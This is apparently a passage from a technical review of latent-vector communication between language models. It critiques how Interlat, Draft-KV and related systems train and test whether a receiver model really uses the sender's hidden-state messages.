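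For the same reason, a large fall in the separation loss means that the outputs became different at many positions. That could be appropriate if the worked solutions refer to the plan throughout. But under teacher forcing, the receiver can predict the second "bathroom" in the robot's reference answer from the first, whatever the message was. The separation loss still rewards a difference there, so an accurate receiver would not minimize it.

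The curriculum may also give the receiver an unintended way to tell the messages apart. In the published loss, the matched message can include text embeddings, but the mismatched message consists entirely of hidden states. If the code follows that formula, the receiver could identify the matched message by its format in ten of the eleven possible mixtures, and separate its outputs without comparing any content. Applying the same mixture to both messages would remove this difference in format.

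### Weighting the tokens that need the message

After training the receiver, Du and colleagues freeze it along with the adapter, then train a new sender to write shorter messages. This sender feeds its last hidden state back as its next input and produces 8 to 128 vectors. It is trained with three losses, each with a weight of 1. The first is the receiver's usual task loss. The second penalizes a difference between the short and full messages in the average direction of their vectors inside the receiver. The third penalizes a difference between the outputs that the two messages lead to.

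The output penalty does not treat every token equally. Its weight at position $t$ is proportional to

$$\max\big(H_t^{\text{none}}-H_t^{\text{full}},\,0\big),$$

where the two terms are the entropy of the receiver's output with no message and with the full one. In the four-room example, the weight is positive at the first "bathroom", where the message settles the room, and zero at the second. The sender therefore has to preserve the information that reduces the receiver's uncertainty, and it can discard the rest without increasing this penalty.

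Weights of this kind could reduce the separation loss's tendency to reward differences where none should exist. They would not help a receiver that already ignores its messages, because every weight would then be zero. They would also be zero for some useful messages. If the receiver gives the kitchen a probability of 0.9 without a message and the bathroom 0.9 with one, the message has reversed its answer, but the entropy is unchanged, so the weight is zero.

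### Comparing messages instead of outputs

Another way to make matched and mismatched messages distinguishable is a contrastive loss on their internal representations. A common one is InfoNCE. For each example, let $u_i$ be a vector representing the prompt and $v_i$ a vector representing its message. In a batch of $N$ examples, the loss for example $i$ is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)},$$

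where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the prompt's vector is closer to its own message than to the others. With two messages and $\tau=0.5$, similarities of 0.8 for the matched message and 0.2 for the other give a loss of 0.263 nats. If both similarities are equal, the loss is $\ln 2$.

Interlat's plot might instead show a contrastive loss with two candidates, which would also start at 0.693 and fall as the model learned to tell them apart. Du and colleagues do refer to their "contrastive objective" when they describe the mismatched messages. But InfoNCE still has a gradient with respect to the similarities when they are equal, so the squared divergence would not explain a plateau in such a loss.

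The separation loss falls only if the receiver's output probabilities depend on the message. InfoNCE can fall because the adapter produces vectors that are easy to match with their prompts, even if the part of the receiver that generates the answer never uses those vectors. A receiver could therefore have a perfect InfoNCE score and still send the robot to the kitchen after every message. At best, a low InfoNCE loss ensures positive signalling.

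InfoNCE doesn't ensure that the message contains the useful information, either. If every example in the batch has a different task, the task's name is enough to match each message with its prompt, and the adapter can discard the room without increasing the loss. Making the match closer may even do harm. *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-Modal Representation Learning*, a study of models that combine different types of input, proves that exact alignment between the types is generally not the best choice for later prediction tasks. In a message channel, if the message's vector becomes identical to the prompt's vector, it contains only what the receiver could already get from the prompt.

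## Did the separation loss work in the Interlat experiments?

The evidence is mixed. Without the separation loss, Interlat's seven-billion-parameter receiver clearly did worse on tasks like those it was trained on, but the published results don't establish that it was ignoring its messages. With the loss, every receiver did better with matched messages than with mismatched ones, but training had directly rewarded that kind of difference.

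### Removing the loss

Du and colleagues tested Interlat in ALFWorld, where an episode succeeds if the receiver reaches the goal within 20 steps. They used 140 "seen" tasks, which resemble the training tasks, and 134 "unseen" tasks, which differ more. Each score is the average of three runs. The Qwen receivers' percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes in 420 seen and 402 unseen episodes, as expected if each run covered every task.

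The table gives success rates for the Qwen2.5-7B receiver. For comparison, the last two rows show the full system with its message removed at test time and a separate model that learned the tasks without any plans.

| Receiver | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 70.48 | 65.42 |
| No separation loss | 58.81 | 60.70 |
| No alignment loss | 56.90 | 53.98 |
| No text embeddings mixed into messages | 33.10 | 20.65 |
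| No adapter | 4.05 | 4.48 |
| Full training, no message at test | 62.14 | 62.19 |
| Separate model, no plans | 65.71 | 62.69 |

Du and colleagues write that without the separation loss, the receiver "learns to ignore the latent communication" and works from its prompt alone. They add that its performance falls back towards a single agent's.

The drop on seen tasks is 11.67 points, or 49 fewer successes in 420 episodes. Each task appears three times, so the episodes are not all independent tests. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points if the three runs of each task were independent, and about 5.7 if they always agreed. Even the larger standard error gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 22.8 points, so the drop is probably real.

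On unseen tasks, the drop is 4.72 points, and even the smaller standard error gives an interval from −1.9 to 11.4. The three runs without the loss also varied much more than those of the full system (±5.50 points, compared with ±0.87), so the results on unseen tasks don't show whether the loss helped.

These intervals cover only the choice of tasks and the randomness within episodes. If the three runs were repeated tests of one trained receiver, the intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which could be large for a system that Du and colleagues describe as unstable without its curriculum.

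### Was the receiver ignoring its messages?

Du and colleagues inferred from the lower success rate that this receiver was neglecting the message. They don't report testing it with a mismatched message or no message, so we can't tell from the results whether its behaviour depended on the message.

On unseen tasks, the receiver scored 60.70%, close to both comparison rows, which is consistent with it ignoring its messages. The scores on seen tasks fit that explanation less well. A receiver that ignored its messages should do about as well as a model that never had any, but this one scored 6.90 points below the separate model and 3.33 points below the full system without a message. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, something other than ignoring messages hurt the receiver, perhaps messages that still affected it without helping.

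The result without the alignment loss is a bigger problem for the inference. That receiver was still trained with the separation loss, which rewarded it for reacting to messages, yet it did slightly worse on seen tasks than the receiver that supposedly ignored them. A success rate in the high fifties can therefore come from a receiver that ignores messages or from one that reacts to them.

Episode lengths don't show whether the separation loss worked either. Without it, the receiver's successful episodes on seen tasks averaged 8.07 steps, close to the separate model's 8.23 and below the full system's 9.41. We would expect this if the receiver ignored the message, but removing the alignment loss instead gave a similar average of 8.16, so the shorter episodes aren't specific to removing the separation loss.

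There is also no reported run without either loss. The receiver trained without the separation loss still had the alignment loss, which also discourages ignoring the messages wherever the written plan affects the receiver's output. The experiment doesn't show what training on the task alone would produce. If the receiver did ignore its messages, either the alignment loss was too weak to prevent it or the plan made little difference to the receiver's output.

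### Replacing the messages

Du and colleagues tested Interlat's fully trained receivers in a condition that replaced each message with one from a different task. Zhang and Emu's audit mistakenly lists Interlat among the systems whose developers did not swap messages.

The table gives success rates for the two Qwen2.5 receivers and LLaMA-3.1-8B. "Zero-mean noise" replaces the whole message with random vectors that have the message's covariance but a mean of zero.

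| Message at test | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 0.5B, seen | 0.5B, unseen | LLaMA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 70.48 | 65.42 | 61.19 | 57.46 | 70.90 |
| Mismatched | 61.43 | 61.94 | 53.57 | 47.01 | 63.43 |
| Zero-mean noise | 60.00 | 61.94 | 13.81 | 13.18 | 66.42 |
| None | 62.14 | 62.19 | 50.48 | 44.03 | 58.40 |

On seen tasks, the 7B receiver did about as well with a mismatched message as with no message, and 9.05 points better with a matched one. This is roughly the result one would hope for if the receiver used the content. On unseen tasks, the pairing gain was 3.48 points, about the size of its standard error even under the more generous assumption about the runs.

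On unseen tasks, LLaMA gained 12.50 points from matched messages and 5.03 from mismatched ones, so about two-fifths of the benefit did not require a message about the right task. It gained 8.02 points from zero-mean noise. Strangely, noise helped more than a real message about another task, although the difference is only 2.99 points and could be chance.

The half-billion-parameter receiver had the largest pairing gain on unseen tasks, 10.45 points. Its collapse with zero-mean noise is weak evidence that it used the message's content, since noise alone can disrupt a model.

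### How much of the message is left in the noise?

Some of the noise controls may still contain information about the task. Du and colleagues averaged each sender message into a single vector and plotted the vectors for 3,119 training tasks. The vectors grouped partly by type of task, such as heating an object or cooling it. In one control, they replaced the message with noise that had a matching mean and covariance. If they took the mean from the message being replaced, as their definitions suggest, the noise still indicated the type of task.

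The 7B receiver scored 64.93% on unseen tasks with this noise, two fewer successes in 402 episodes than with the real messages. Either the receiver made almost no use of the message on these tasks, or it used only what the average preserves. On seen tasks it scored 65.71% with the noise, 4.77 points lower than with the real messages.

Even zero-mean noise may carry some of the message's content. A full message has about 440 vectors, each with thousands of dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from those vectors alone describes only the directions in which they vary. Noise drawn from it is a random mixture of their deviations from the mean. LLaMA's good score with this noise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't depend on the content, and the mismatched message is the safer control.

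White noise is the most puzzling case. The half-billion-parameter receiver scored 57.38% on seen tasks and 57.21% on unseen ones with white noise, and the unseen result is only one success fewer than with matched messages. If white noise replaced the message, the receiver didn't need the message's content on unseen tasks.

Du and colleagues don't make clear whether they added white noise to the message or replaced the message with it. They list the noise among perturbations added to the message, but define it as a random draw of the same length, which sounds like a replacement. Addition seems more likely to me, because of that listing and because replacing the message with the other kind of zero-mean noise cut the score to 13.18%. If the noise was small compared with the sender's states, adding it would have left most of the message readable. Checking the code would settle this, and until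 someone does, the result shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

Du and colleagues also tried keeping only part of each message. With LLaMA on seen tasks, whole messages gave 70.71% and no message gave 63.57%. Keeping 10% to 90% of the message gave scores between 59.82% and 65.27%, with no clear trend. Losing a tenth of the message apparently removed the whole benefit. The 7B Qwen receiver did best on seen tasks with half the message, at 72.14%, but keeping half gave 61.19% on unseen tasks, slightly worse than no message.

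A receiver that reads a plan should do gradually worse as more of the plan is removed. The irregular scores could be due to chance, but they could also arise because the receivers never saw shortened messages in training, where the curriculum filled the missing part with text embeddings.

### Why the matched–mismatched gap is weaker evidence here

A pairing gain is a good test in a system trained only on its task. Nothing in that training directly rewards the receiver for doing badly with a mismatched message, so the gain is a side effect of how the receiver solves the task. Interlat's training, however, rewarded the receiver for giving different outputs for matched messages and messages from other tasks, and the test also used messages from other tasks. If the training succeeded, some pairing gain should appear whether or not the receiver learned to follow the sender's plan.

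Comparing the receiver's scores with those under silence should show whether it got better with the right message or worse with the wrong one. In the science-question experiment by Gazzaev and colleagues, the receiver did far worse with a mismatched message than with silence. In Interlat, the receiver never scored more than 0.71 points lower with mismatched messages than with silence, and it often scored higher. This counts in favour of the system, because a receiver that had mainly learned to fail on wrong messages should have done clearly worse with them than with silence.

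But removing the message may give an unfairly low baseline. The receiver always had some message in training, and its prompt announces a step-by-step plan just before the message. If Du and colleagues left that sentence in when they removed the message, the receiver was told to expect a plan it didn't get. This could explain why the full 7B system without a message did worse on seen tasks than the separate model that had never had plans.

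On seen tasks, the 7B receiver scored 4.77 points above that separate model with matched messages and 4.28 points below it with mismatched ones. The half-billion-parameter receiver scored 4.05 points above and 3.57 points below. Against this baseline, almost half of the pairing gain on seen tasks would be harm from the wrong message. The separate model is also an imperfect baseline because it was trained differently, but the comparison shows how much the interpretation depends on the choice of baseline.

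The gap also doesn't show what information the receiver uses from the message, because a receiver that only checked whether the message fit the task in the prompt could also produce a gap. Swapping messages between two tasks of the same type would be a harder test, especially if the tasks had the same objects and differed only in the sensible order of search.

### The case for genuine use

Du and colleagues conclude that the receiver understands task-specific information in the messages, and the results give this some support. All five comparisons in the table favour matched messages over mismatched ones, across two model families and a large range of model sizes. Several of the individual gaps are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The fully trained receivers almost certainly respond to something that differs between messages.

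The abstract also reports that Interlat outperforms its baselines even across heterogeneous models, so the channel does not seem to require a sender and receiver that are versions of the same model. But a receiver that ignored its messages could do just as well with a sender from another family, so this result needs its own mismatched condition before it can support the claim that the receiver uses the messages' content.

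Du and colleagues also trained a 7B model with full written plans. It scored 67.14% on seen tasks and 64.93% on unseen ones, only 1.43 and 2.24 points better than the model without plans. For the model with half a billion parameters, written plans added less than a point on either set. The plans themselves were apparently not very useful, which complicates Du and colleagues' case. However, receivers with latent messages did better than those with written plans in all four comparisons, which supports it.

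Interlat's explanation is that hidden states preserve alternatives that the sender discards when it picks each word. This is possible, but the comparison changes the training as well as the message. Interlat's receivers also trained with two extra losses and a mixture of message formats, which could have made them better at the tasks independently of the sender.

The Interlat paper also reports that successful episodes take longer with latent messages, and suggests that the receiver explores more because it can see several possible plans. But for the 7B receiver on seen tasks, successful episodes took 9.41 steps with the message and 10.19 without it, so reading the message can't explain the longer episodes. The 0.5B receiver did show the expected pattern, taking 10.55 steps with the message and 8.23 without it.

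The results for compressed messages are also mixed. With messages of 8 to 128 vectors from a sender trained to shorten them, the frozen 7B receiver scored 66.43% to 68.10% on seen tasks, which is better than with silence. On unseen tasks, it scored 60.45% to 62.94% with these messages and 62.19% with silence. LLaMA scored at least 64.89% on unseen tasks with compressed messages and 58.40% with silence, so the compressed messages kept about half or more of the full message's benefit.

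### Has anyone reproduced the result?

There seems to be no independent test of the separation loss. The closest is a pilot study in *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which builds on Interlat with two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The study examined whether a trained channel still works when a different model replaces the sender.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Qwen receiver answered 12.00% correctly with the original sender, 0.50% with no message and 0.67% with the replacement sender. On ALFWorld, the corresponding scores were 23.63%, 0.25% and 0.00%. These ALFWorld scores are not comparable with Interlat's because they measure how often the receiver predicted the exact next action in a recorded solution, not how often it finished the task.

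The scores without a message are close to zero, which suggests that the receiver could not see the problem. This was certainly true in the main *LatBridge* experiments, where the receiver got a fixed instruction and everything about the individual task had to come through the channel. Under those conditions, the prompt offers no shortcut. The pilot shows that an Interlat-style channel can carry what a receiver needs, including on mathematics, but it can't show whether a separation loss keeps a receiver from guessing when it could guess correctly without the message.

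In the main experiments, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues trained their adapters with ordinary cross-entropy and no separation loss, then replaced the states reaching the receiver with states from another example of the same subject or task type. For larger Qwen receivers, average accuracy on MATH was 22.7% with the right states and 0.4% with the wrong ones. On ALFWorld actions, the swap lowered it from 30.4% to 7.5%. The receivers depended on the messages' content without being rewarded for telling messages apart, presumably because they had no other information to use.

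*LatBridge* also has a faster mode that shows how easily a sender can become unnecessary. This mode builds the receiver's input directly from the text of the task instead of processing the sender's states. With the larger models, it raised average accuracy from 28.7% to 50.5% on MATH and from 28.0% to 44.8% on ALFWorld actions. The scores were therefore identical whichever model was supposed to be the sender.

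### The experiment that would settle it

The missing test is to give mismatched messages to the Interlat receiver that was trained without the separation loss. If the receiver was ignoring its messages, its output will stay the same. If its output changes, Du and colleagues' explanation for the drop is wrong or at least incomplete, and the loss must have helped in some other way.

Success rates alone would be too crude to show whether the receiver responds to the message. If swapping messages changed the outcome of one task in ten, half of them for the better, an equivalence test on 140 tasks could reliably rule out only average effects of about 8 percentage points or more. The receiver's output probabilities are much more sensitive, and Interlat's training code already compares them under matched and mismatched messages to compute the separation loss. Setting the weight of that loss to zero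 while still recording its value would show, at every training step, whether the receiver was responding to the message.

The same run should include a receiver trained with neither the separation loss nor the alignment loss, to show what ordinary training does. Training a 7B receiver took Du and colleagues about six hours on eight A100 GPUs, so repeating each version several times would not take much compute.

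## What other training methods make a receiver depend on message content?

A receiver can learn to use messages without any reward for reacting to them. The receivers in *LatBridge* came to depend on messages because their prompts contained nothing about the individual task. Most receivers see the task, so developers need other ways to get them to use the message. They can train the receiver to read messages before it answers questions, give the sender facts that the receiver lacks, or hide the prompt in some training examples.

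### Reading before answering

In Draft-KV, the sender writes a draft answer of up to 512 tokens. It then processes the question and the draft together and sends the keys and values for the draft's tokens as the message. A token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the sender's states for the question are the same whether or not it goes on to answer. Its states for the draft also depend on what it has written so far.

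Four of the receiver's layers read the message. At each of them, Wu and colleagues train two matrices that convert the sender's keys and values into the receiver's format. Leaving out normalisation and the output projection, the receiver's state $h$ at such a layer becomes

$$h+\mathrm{SelfAttn}(h)+g\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the converted value at message position $j$, $a_j$ is the attention it gets and $g$ is a trained gate between −1 and 1. The weights $a_j$ add up to one over the message alone, so the message doesn't compete with the prompt for attention. But once the gate is open, an irrelevant message will usually change the receiver's state too.

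Training has three stages, all with teacher forcing. In the first, the receiver learns to copy text out of the message. The sender processes a conversation from OpenHermes, and the message contains the sender's states for the final reply and for a key unique to that example. The receiver sees only an instruction to output the hidden message exactly, and this instruction is the same for every example, so it gives no clue to the reply. With a 1.7-billion-parameter sender and a half-billion-parameter receiver, the loss fell from 3.71 to 0.47 nats per token in the first 1,000 of 16,000 updates, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 2% to 63%.

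In the second stage, the message comes from the sender's own draft. The receiver sees the same conversation as the sender and learns to produce the dataset's reference answer, which the sender never saw. Some drafts are wrong, so the receiver can't minimise the loss by copying them. Every fifth update returns to the copying task. Even so, the copying loss jumped to 2.14 nats within 250 updates before recovering to 0.74 by the end of the stage, so learning to answer can evidently disrupt the receiver's ability to read the message, at least for a while.

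The third stage uses multiple-choice science questions from ARC, and the receiver has to write out the text of the correct option. For each question, the training code computes the average loss per token with the matched message, with a mismatched one and with none. It then minimises

$$N_{\text{matched}}+0.1\,\max\big(0,\;N_{\text{mismatched}}-N_{\text{none}}-0.1\big).$$

The second term, the guard, is zero unless the mismatched message raises the receiver's loss more than 0.1 nats per token above its loss with no message. Past that threshold, the term pushes the increase down.

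Suppose the household robot's receiver gives the correct room a probability of 0.70 with no message, and the answer is a single token. The guard allows this probability to fall to 0.63 after a mismatched message without a penalty. If it falls to 0.20, the drop in log-probability exceeds the allowance by 1.15 nats, and the penalty is 0.115. The allowance grows with the length of the answer. Over ten tokens it adds up to one nat, so the probability of the whole answer can fall to 37% of its value with no message before the penalty applies.

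Wu and colleagues also block gradients through $N_{\text{none}}$. This makes no difference in Draft-KV, because the receiver has no trainable weights when the channel is off. It would matter in a system that trains the receiver itself, because without the block the receiver could reduce the penalty by getting worse at answering without a message.

### Does a better sender give better answers?

The table gives the accuracy of the receiver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on MMLU-Redux with Qwen3 senders of four sizes. The receiver scored 37.45% alone. In the "draft as text" column, it read the sender's draft as ordinary text.

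| Sender | Sender alone (%) | Draft as text (%) | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.19 | 42.56 | 46.11 | 36.59 |
| 1.7B | 61.47 | 60.19 | 65.07 | 36.84 |
| 4B | 73.79 | 71.15 | 75.98 | 25.80 |
| 8B | 75.04 | 72.05 | 78.04 | 36.40 |

Draft-KV's accuracy rose by 31.93 points from the smallest sender to the largest, slightly more than the sender's own accuracy, while C2C's rose by 3.54. Draft-KV's interface has the same number of parameters for all four senders, so the improvement can't come from a larger adapter. Draft length doesn't explain it either, since the 4B sender wrote shorter drafts than the 1.7B one.

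Wu and colleagues found positive system and pairing gains in all 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark where both models saw the same question. The system gain averaged 24.24 points and the pairing gain averaged 25.65. These averages are close, so nearly all of the pairing gain comes from the right message improving answers rather than the wrong one making them worse.

The system is much less impressive when compared with the sender. With the 8B sender, it was 3.00 points more accurate than the sender alone. The sender took 11.87 of the 12.02 seconds per question to write its draft, so anyone who can run the sender could use its answer instead, in about the same time.

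The receiver sometimes departs from the sender's answer, usually for the better. With the 1.7B sender on ARC-Challenge, it corrected 58 of the sender's 241 errors and got wrong only 10 of the 931 questions the sender had answered correctly. On MMLU-Redux, it corrected 13.8% of the errors and lost 2.8% of the correct answers, compared with 9.0% when it read the same drafts as text.

Some of these corrections may come from how the answers were scored. Wu and colleagues extracted the sender's answer from its draft, which could run out of tokens or end with the wrong letter after sound reasoning. In one of their examples, the sender writes that intact skin means a closed fracture and then selects a compound one. The receiver always produces a valid letter because they score the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The comparison with text is also uneven because they trained the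 latent interface to read drafts but did not train the receiver to read them as text.

It is less clear what the receiver takes from the draft. Many of the published drafts end by naming an answer letter, and the receiver might be using little else. In all three published examples of mismatched messages, it chose the correct letter for the question the message came from. With mismatched messages from the 4B sender, it scored 25.80% on MMLU-Redux, about what it would get by copying unrelated letters. But it scored well above that with the other senders, so it can't have been copying letters every time.

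Wu and colleagues argue against this explanation with a test that averaged the interface's output over five mismatched messages. With the two larger senders they tested, accuracy fell below what the receiver scored alone. They think this would not happen if the channel carried only letters, but averaging messages that name different letters could also push the receiver towards arbitrary options. A more direct test would show the sender the same options in a different order from the receiver's. If the receiver was copying letters, it should then choose the wrong option even when the sender had the right answer.

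### What each stage contributes

Wu and colleagues removed one part at a time from the version with the 1.7B sender and retrained it after each removal. The table gives accuracy in percent with matched and mismatched messages.

| Version | ARC-Challenge, matched | ARC-Challenge, mismatched | MMLU-Redux, matched | MMLU-Redux, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 83.53 | 37.63 | 65.07 | 36.84 |
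| No copying stage | 76.71 | 37.97 | 52.40 | 35.82 |
| No second stage | 80.03 | 38.31 | 55.40 | 36.15 |
| No guard | 82.94 | 35.92 | 64.68 | 36.24 |
| States for the question, not the draft | 49.83 | 49.66 | 43.59 | 43.50 |

The copying stage adds 12.67 points on MMLU-Redux and 6.82 on ARC-Challenge, and the second stage adds 9.67 and 3.50. Both stages help more on MMLU-Redux, which isn't used in training, probably because the third stage trains on ARC questions and can make up for some weaknesses there.

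These results don't establish that the order of the stages matters. The version without the copying stage had 9,000 updates instead of 25,000, and Wu and colleagues did not replace the missing updates with other training. Every fifth update also still trained it to copy. A fairer test of the order would mix the same number of copying and answering updates from the start. Each version was also trained only once.

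Learning to read messages is not enough to make a receiver depend on their content. The version in the last row of the table went through the same copying stage but had almost no pairing gain. It still scored 9.73 points above the receiver alone on ARC-Challenge and 6.14 points above it on MMLU-Redux, so the interface had learned to improve the receiver regardless of the message.

The guard did little to make the receiver use message content. Removing it slightly increased the pairing gain on ARC-Challenge, from 45.90 to 47.02 points, because accuracy fell more with mismatched messages than with matched ones. A developer who selected models by pairing gain would therefore have chosen the version without the guard, even though it was less accurate with matched messages.

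On held-out ARC questions, mismatched messages raised the receiver's loss to 3.72 nats per token without the guard and 1.71 with it, compared with about 1.23 under silence. Accuracy changed much less, perhaps because the guard trained the receiver on written answers while the benchmarks scored its choice of letter. The receiver alone also scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a wrong message could not lower its score much.

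### Splitting the evidence between the models

Wu and colleagues also tested Draft-KV on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence. They gave both models the question and split the evidence between them at random. On HotpotQA, the 0.5B receiver alone gave exactly the expected answer 32.28% of the time, and the 8B sender alone 35.21%. Together they reached 42.48%, which is good evidence that the receiver combined the sender's evidence with its own.

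This did not work for every pair. With the 0.6B sender, matched messages lowered the receiver's score to 21.91%, while mismatched ones lowered it to 14.47%. The receiver was sensitive to the content but would have done better without the messages. Matched messages lowered the score in six of the 14 combinations of models and datasets.

Mismatched messages also did much more harm here than on the ordinary benchmarks. Averaged over the 14 combinations, they left the receiver 10.98 points below its score with no message, and this harm made up about four-fifths of the pairing gain. With the 8B sender, mismatched messages cut the HotpotQA score to 15.05%. The guard had trained only on multiple-choice science questions, and any protection it gave there did not carry over to these tasks.

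Gazzaev and colleagues divided the facts during training as well as testing. They used diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Each message was four vectors of 128 numbers. They kept the language models frozen and trained a new adapter for each task.

In one synthetic task, the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts divided between the models. The examples come in pairs that give the receiver the same context but change one of the sender's facts, and with it the correct answer. As with balanced pairs in visual question answering, a receiver that ignores its messages gets at least one of the two wrong.

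The adapter learned partly by imitating a model that had all the facts in one context. Another loss term, with a weight of 0.2 and applied to a quarter of each batch, rewarded it for distinguishing the two versions of the sender's fact. This separation loss avoids the main weakness of Interlat's because both messages fit the prompt equally well.

Accuracy on new chains was 8.6% without a message, 9.3% with a mismatched message, and 72.9% with the matched one. Gazzaev and colleagues did not report results without the separation term, so the paired examples alone may have been enough.

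Their science questions come from QASC, where combining two known facts leads to one of eight answer options. Each model was given the question, the options, one of the two facts and four irrelevant statements, and the models exchanged messages four times before the receiver answered. The receiver scored 80.8% with matched messages and 46.8% with mismatched ones.

The adapter's training on this task may explain both numbers. Gazzaev and colleagues first trained the encoder so that a classifier could read the correct answer's label from the message. The sender could see the options too, so its message may have conveyed which option it favored more than the fact it held. The mismatched messages all came from questions with a different label, so they would then have favored a wrong option and lowered accuracy in this way. They don't report how often the sender would have been right alone, so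 it is hard to tell whether the receiver combined two facts or adopted a better guess from the sender.

A single message sent just before the receiver's decision raised accuracy to 87.8%, 7.0 points higher than four rounds, and required three passes through the models instead of nine. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages contain provisional conclusions that interfere with each model's reading of its own evidence. They did not report results with mismatched messages for this schedule, so the large pairing gain was measured only on the less accurate four-round version.

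Late messages do not always work better. In the lookup task where one model has the slot and the other has the table of codes, a single late message gave 10.8% accuracy, close to the 9.8% with no message. The second model can't look up the right code until it has the slot. With one message in each direction, accuracy was 100%.

Dividing the facts encourages the receiver to use the message, but it requires training data with identified facts that can be assigned separately. The skill may also not transfer to other tasks. Gazzaev and colleagues found no detectable benefit when they tried an adapter on a different task without retraining it.

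### Hiding the question during training

If a dataset doesn't come with separate facts, a developer can hide the whole question from the receiver in some examples. In the earlier example with four options, a message could reduce the receiver's loss by at most 0.435 nats if the prompt supported a 90% guess and 1.386 nats if it gave no clue. Hiding the prompt that supports a 90% guess half the time would raise the average maximum reduction from 0.435 to 0.911 nats, about double.

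Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, used this method for a system they call dense latent communication. The message is the sender's key-value cache for the question. In the first phase, an adapter learns to convert this cache into the one the receiver would have computed from the same text, by minimising the squared difference between the two. In the second phase, the receiver must produce a worked answer from the converted cache, and its prompt includes the question in only some examples.

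When only the sender had seen the problem, the receiver scored 81.58% to 91.43% on GSM8K and 64.00% to 81.60% on MATH-500 across six pairs of Qwen3 models. Under the same conditions, C2C scored at most 3.00% on MATH-500. The receiver could not have solved these problems reliably without knowing the question, so it must have gotten the question from the message.

This doesn't show that the receiver uses the message when the question is also visible to it. A receiver trained in both conditions could learn to read messages only when the prompt is missing. Chen and colleagues' design makes that somewhat harder because the receiver stays frozen and the adapter, which processes only the sender's cache, can't weaken the message when the question is visible. But the frozen receiver may still attend to the message less when its own prompt contains the same information.

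An experiment with two copies of Qwen3-4B suggests that a receiver depends more on the message when it can't see the question. Chen and colleagues kept a selected part of the cache and set the rest to zero. When the receiver could see the question, keeping only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for the whole cache. When it couldn't, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. This channel was untrained, so the difference comes from redundancy between the question and the cache, not from anything the receiver had learned about messages.

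The first phase of training may also limit what the sender can add. If the adapter succeeds completely, the message is identical to the cache that the receiver would have produced itself. Such a message would let the receiver read a question it had not been shown, but would add nothing if the receiver could already see the question. The second phase can move the message away from that target, but some evidence suggests that the sender's ability still matters little. Wu and colleagues calculated from the published MMLU-Redux results that replacing an 8B sender with a 14B one raised the sender's accuracy by 4.48 points but the system's by only 0.77.

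In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues compared their system against text messages, C2C and the receiver alone, but not against mismatched caches. A mismatched-cache comparison would be especially useful for their HotpotQA test, where two senders each read some of the documents before the question arrived. With 8B senders and a 4B receiver, the system gave exactly the expected answer 55.97% of the time, compared with 35.88% for the receiver alone with all the documents in its prompt.

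Since that receiver already had all the information, the extra 20 points are more likely to come from training on the task than from the messages' content. Chen and colleagues trained the interface on HotpotQA but not the receivers they compared it with. The arrangement of the prompt also matters a great deal. When they forwarded the senders' complete documents as text, labeled by sender, the score fell to 23.84%.

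A message in *J-Comm* has two parts, vectors supplied at the receiver's input and signals added at a middle layer, but the mismatched control swaps only the signals. On 198 graduate-level science questions, a Llama receiver averaged 40 correct answers alone, 71 with the input vectors, 75 with both parts, and 69 when the middle-layer signals came from another question. The pairing gain for those signals is therefore 75 minus 69, or 6 questions. The input vectors added 31 correct answers, but without a mismatched version of the vectors, there is no way to tell how many of the 31 depended on the vectors' content.

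### Rewarding a difference or limiting harm

The separation loss and the guard both use mismatched messages, but they can push the receiver in opposite directions. Suppose the robot chooses between two rooms and gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 in silence and 0.9 after the matched message. The table shows how each term treats three possible responses to a mismatched message, with a weight of 0.5 for the separation loss and the published weight for the guard.

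| Probability of the correct room after a mismatched message | Reward from the separation loss (nats) | Penalty from the guard (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.151 |

The separation loss gives its largest reward when the wrong message misleads the robot, which is also the only case the guard penalises. A robot that ignored every message would incur no penalty from the guard, because a mismatched message would do no harm, so the guard can't teach a receiver to use messages. In Draft-KV, the receiver has to learn that from the copying stage and the ordinary loss with matched messages.

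Interlat's training directly rewards a pairing gain, the gap between the receiver's performance with matched and mismatched messages. The guard in Draft-KV works against this gap by limiting how badly the receiver does with a mismatched message. A large pairing gain after training with such a guard is therefore better evidence that the receiver benefits from the right content.

There is still a good case for rewarding dependence. When only the sender knows where the mug is, a receiver that relies only on its prompt has to guess. The receiver also cannot tell when a reported location is false, so if it follows true reports, it will follow false ones too. Penalising the errors that false reports cause would therefore also penalise relying on the message, which is the behaviour the developer wants.

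Limiting the harm from a wrong message makes the most sense when the receiver can tell that the message is wrong. If the request is for a mug and the message is a plan for heating an egg, the receiver should work from the prompt. Software that connects many models could deliver a message to the wrong receiver or reuse an old one, and these mistakes should not always lead to a confident wrong answer. Draft-KV's guard did not reduce accuracy on matched messages, which was slightly higher with the guard than without it.

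A capable sender is more likely to make a mistake while addressing the right question than to address the wrong one. The guard doesn't train the receiver to catch such mistakes, and Wu and colleagues say their tests don't measure whether it does. A developer could add drafts with known errors to the training data, but the receiver could learn to reject them only if it had some way to check them.

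It would therefore make sense to choose the training term by the kind of mismatch. When two messages fit the same prompt but contain different facts, the receiver should answer them differently, which a separation loss rewards. When a message is about an unrelated task, the guard is better because it trains the receiver to rely on the prompt. The two terms would then apply to different examples, so they would not conflict.

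The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What training compares | Main cost | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
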